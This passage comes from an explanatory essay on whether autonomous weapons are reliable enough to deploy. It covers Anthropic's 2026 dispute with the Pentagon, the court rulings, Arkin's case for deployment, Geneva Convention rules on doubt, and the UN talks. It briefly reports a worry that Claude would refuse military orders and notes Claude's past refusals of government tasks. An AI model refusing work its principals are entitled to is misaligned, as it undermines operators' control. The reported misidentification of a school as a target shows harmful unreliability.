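Several of her figures are out of date. For example, she cites a finding that GPT-4 planned successfully in only about 12% of attempts, and today's models are much more capable. Her condition for lifting the ban does not depend on those figures, but it may be stricter than necessary. Testers can measure how often a system fails even if they can't predict each failure. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, although nobody can predict when one will misread a shadow.

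Engineers who don't know what causes a system's failures cannot tell whether a measured failure rate will hold outside the test conditions. This is a bigger problem for weapons than for taxis, because a taxi company can add new streets gradually, while an army has an enemy who changes the conditions on purpose. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) argues that no design will eliminate hallucinations, and examines how scientists can still draw reliable conclusions from generative models. Scientists can repeat an experiment before acting on a suspicious result, but an autonomous weapon has no equivalent step before it acts.

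Cummings acknowledges that such systems are too unreliable to use without close supervision, yet developers cannot make them reliable without exposing them to the real world. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, she recommends that governments build physical test ranges instead of relying only on simulation. Her prohibition would not cover the example drone, because its classifier sorts images and does not generate anything, but she has serious doubts about any use of AI for targeting.

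### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the argument from doubt became part of a contract dispute. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 and signed a $200 million contract with the company in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

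In February, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that frontier AI systems, the most advanced general-purpose models, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. His objection to fully autonomous weapons would therefore lapse if someone showed that they were reliable enough and put proper oversight in place.

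The statement did not give a failure rate or say what rate the company would accept, so outsiders could not check the claim. Anthropic knows its models better than most, but it also has a reputation to protect. In the later Vals study, Anthropic's own model often marked a school as a target. That result is consistent with the claim, although the study did not test a weapon.

The Pentagon answered that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, rather than claiming that Claude was reliable enough, as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports. Its case was about who decides. In April the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that the military needs full access to any model in its sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the president and the department and "not a tech company", MeriTalk reports. Commanders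 have a good reason not to depend on a supplier's permission during an operation, but a supplier that openly refuses one use in advance leaves the buyer free to choose another.

On 3 March Hegseth instead declared the company a supply-chain risk to national security. The government issued two such designations under separate laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts, with opposite results.

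Judge Rita Lin in California blocked one of the two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in March and ruled it unlawful in August. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that she found officials had wanted to make "a public example" of the company for criticising the government. A federal appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend the other. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

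The same court upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the department considered necessary and covered by contract, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that they made no difference. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

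*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The court relied instead on the company's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. It also cited Claude's past refusals of government tasks, which Anthropic later resolved.

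Both sides were therefore worried about reliability. Anthropic feared that a weapon running on Claude would attack the wrong people, and the Pentagon feared that Claude would refuse an order. A model can have both faults, and fixing one may make the other worse, as with the example drone's threshold.

For now Anthropic cannot work on Pentagon contracts, and defence contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the department, though other federal agencies can still use it. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Neither court has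 ruled on whether frontier models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and a rehearing is unlikely to settle that question.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, thinks the public argument over companies' "red lines" distracts from the real problem, the models' inaccuracy. She says their accuracy is often around 50%. It is hard to judge any particular weapon from that figure without knowing the task it refers to, but she is right that changing the contract would not make the model more accurate.

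### The case for deploying anyway

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, has long argued that autonomous weapons could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. A machine does not need to protect its own life, so it can hold fire until it has a better view. It also does not act out of fear, anger or revenge. Arkin made this case in *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties, so Calling for a Ban Now Is Premature* (2015).

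Arkin's comparison can make some doubt irrelevant. If human crews wrongly attacked 2% of other objects, they would make 1,900 wrong attacks in the 95,000 encounters of the earlier example. The drone would make 950 at the higher of the two failure rates the engineers considered possible. Officials would not need to know which rate was correct, because the drone would make fewer wrong attacks than the crews at either one.

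The result is very different if the crews are careful. The drone's 104 expected wrong attacks amount to about 1 in 920 encounters, so crews with a lower error rate are safer on average, at least until the engineers have resolved their doubt. Arkin's argument therefore answers the doubt only when someone has measured the crews' error rate and has good evidence for the drone's worst plausible rate in war. He has supported a moratorium on deployment until the machines meet the required standard, so his position is closer to the argument from doubt than the title of his article suggests.

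A fair comparison between soldiers and autonomous weapons would include soldiers' deliberate crimes as well as their mistaken identifications. A drone has no malice, but it will attack whatever its target profile describes, so someone could still use it to commit an atrocity, such as firing on a village, that a soldier can refuse to carry out.

Waiting can also lead to more deaths on the side that holds back. NDU Press (2017) expects autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to reduce a country's own losses, but warns that this might make the country more willing to fight. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants enforceable restrictions, but says AI has helped to make up for exhausted forces in Ukraine.

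Suppose that every 20 tanks the example drone destroys save the life of one soldier. In 1,000 missions it destroys about 4,750 tanks and saves about 240 soldiers. If each wrong attack kills one person, the expected number of people killed this way is 104, so on a simple count of lives, deploying the drone is better than keeping it in storage forever. Spending one day on ten test flights first is better still. Two or three soldiers would die because of the delay, but the flights would almost certainly expose a drone that would otherwise kill 950 people.

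The numbers are invented, and the law does not let commanders simply trade civilian lives for soldiers' lives. But the example shows that the harm from delay is a good reason to reject endless testing and a poor reason to skip a test that could change the decision. If the doubt concerns conditions that no test can reproduce, there is less to gain from delay, and commanders may have to choose between a restricted mission and no mission.

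Military officials also worry that an enemy will not wait to deploy autonomous weapons. Scharre (2018) quotes Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, as saying in 2016 that others "are not going to be as constrained as we are". *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes this as a refrain among several great powers. The fear is more concrete now because Russia reportedly already uses fully autonomous drones.

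The example drone would make just as many mistakes if the enemy had one like it, but a government might accept a higher failure rate because holding back would be more dangerous. Scharre thought that a country fighting for its existence could logically take bigger risks. He was less sure that it would need fully autonomous weapons for attack, because a person in a nearby aircraft might still approve targets over a short-range, jam-resistant link. Whether that would work depends on how good the jamming is, which trials would need to test.

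Supporters often add, correctly, that nobody has ever proved a weapon fully reliable. This answers anyone who demands a failure rate of zero, but the argument from doubt requires only an acceptable rate and some grounds for believing in it. A gunner who knows that 2% of the shells fall short can keep the line of fire away from a village, while one who has no idea whether the rate is 2% or 40% cannot plan around the problem.

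### What the law says about doubt

The law of war has rules for doubt, and they already apply to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. The most relevant are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions:

- Article 50 requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one.
- Article 52 covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as schools and houses. An attacker who doubts whether one is contributing to military action must presume that it is not.
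- Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the expected harm is excessive.

In an autonomous weapon, doubt about a particular target, which the presumptions in Articles 50 and 52 address, is connected to doubt about the weapon itself. If the drone attacks objects that score 0.9, and the scores are accurate, one in ten of those objects is not a tank. A soldier who saw a one in ten chance that a vehicle was a tractor would probably have to look again. Software can similarly hold fire unless an object reaches a higher score, but if its scores overstate its accuracy, as they did in a program the US Air Force tried, it could follow a rule on doubt exactly and still attack the wrong things.

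The protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers its presumptions. When Britain ratified it, the government declared that the presumptions apply only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but since 2023 the Pentagon's law of war manual has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

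Article 57 supports the argument from doubt more strongly, because a commander who has no idea how often the drone fails cannot estimate the harm to civilians. If a version that asks an operator before each attack is available and would work as well, the commander also has a strong legal reason to use it. The duty to call off an attack is also a problem for a drone without a data link, since nobody can reach it after launch. But the article requires only "feasible" precautions, which depend on the circumstances, and an empty valley poses far less difficulty than a town. The article is therefore a stronger objection to particular missions than to owning the weapon.

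### The Red Cross proposal and the UN talks

The treaty that the ICRC proposes would go further by banning weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand or predict. This comes close to writing the argument from doubt into law, because the lack of knowledge would make a weapon illegal even if no one had shown that it fails often.

Much would depend on what "sufficiently" means. The makers of the current example drone know that it attacks about 1 in 100 objects that are not targets, so its behaviour is predictable on average, although nobody can say which ones it will hit. An untested successor might be far better but still count as unpredictable. A ban based only on predictability could therefore allow the worse drone and forbid the better one, so other limits on use in the treaty would matter too. The treaty's ban on weapons that target people would remain even if engineers showed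 that such weapons almost never made mistakes.

In November 2026, governments had a chance to start negotiating binding rules at a review conference in Geneva of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations, and around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision.

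The talks ended in a compromise in the early hours of 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts has two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

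The ICRC said that governments had missed an opportunity. It urged them to act on an October resolution from a General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations. A treaty outside the convention would not need the consent of the United States or Russia, but it would not bind them either.
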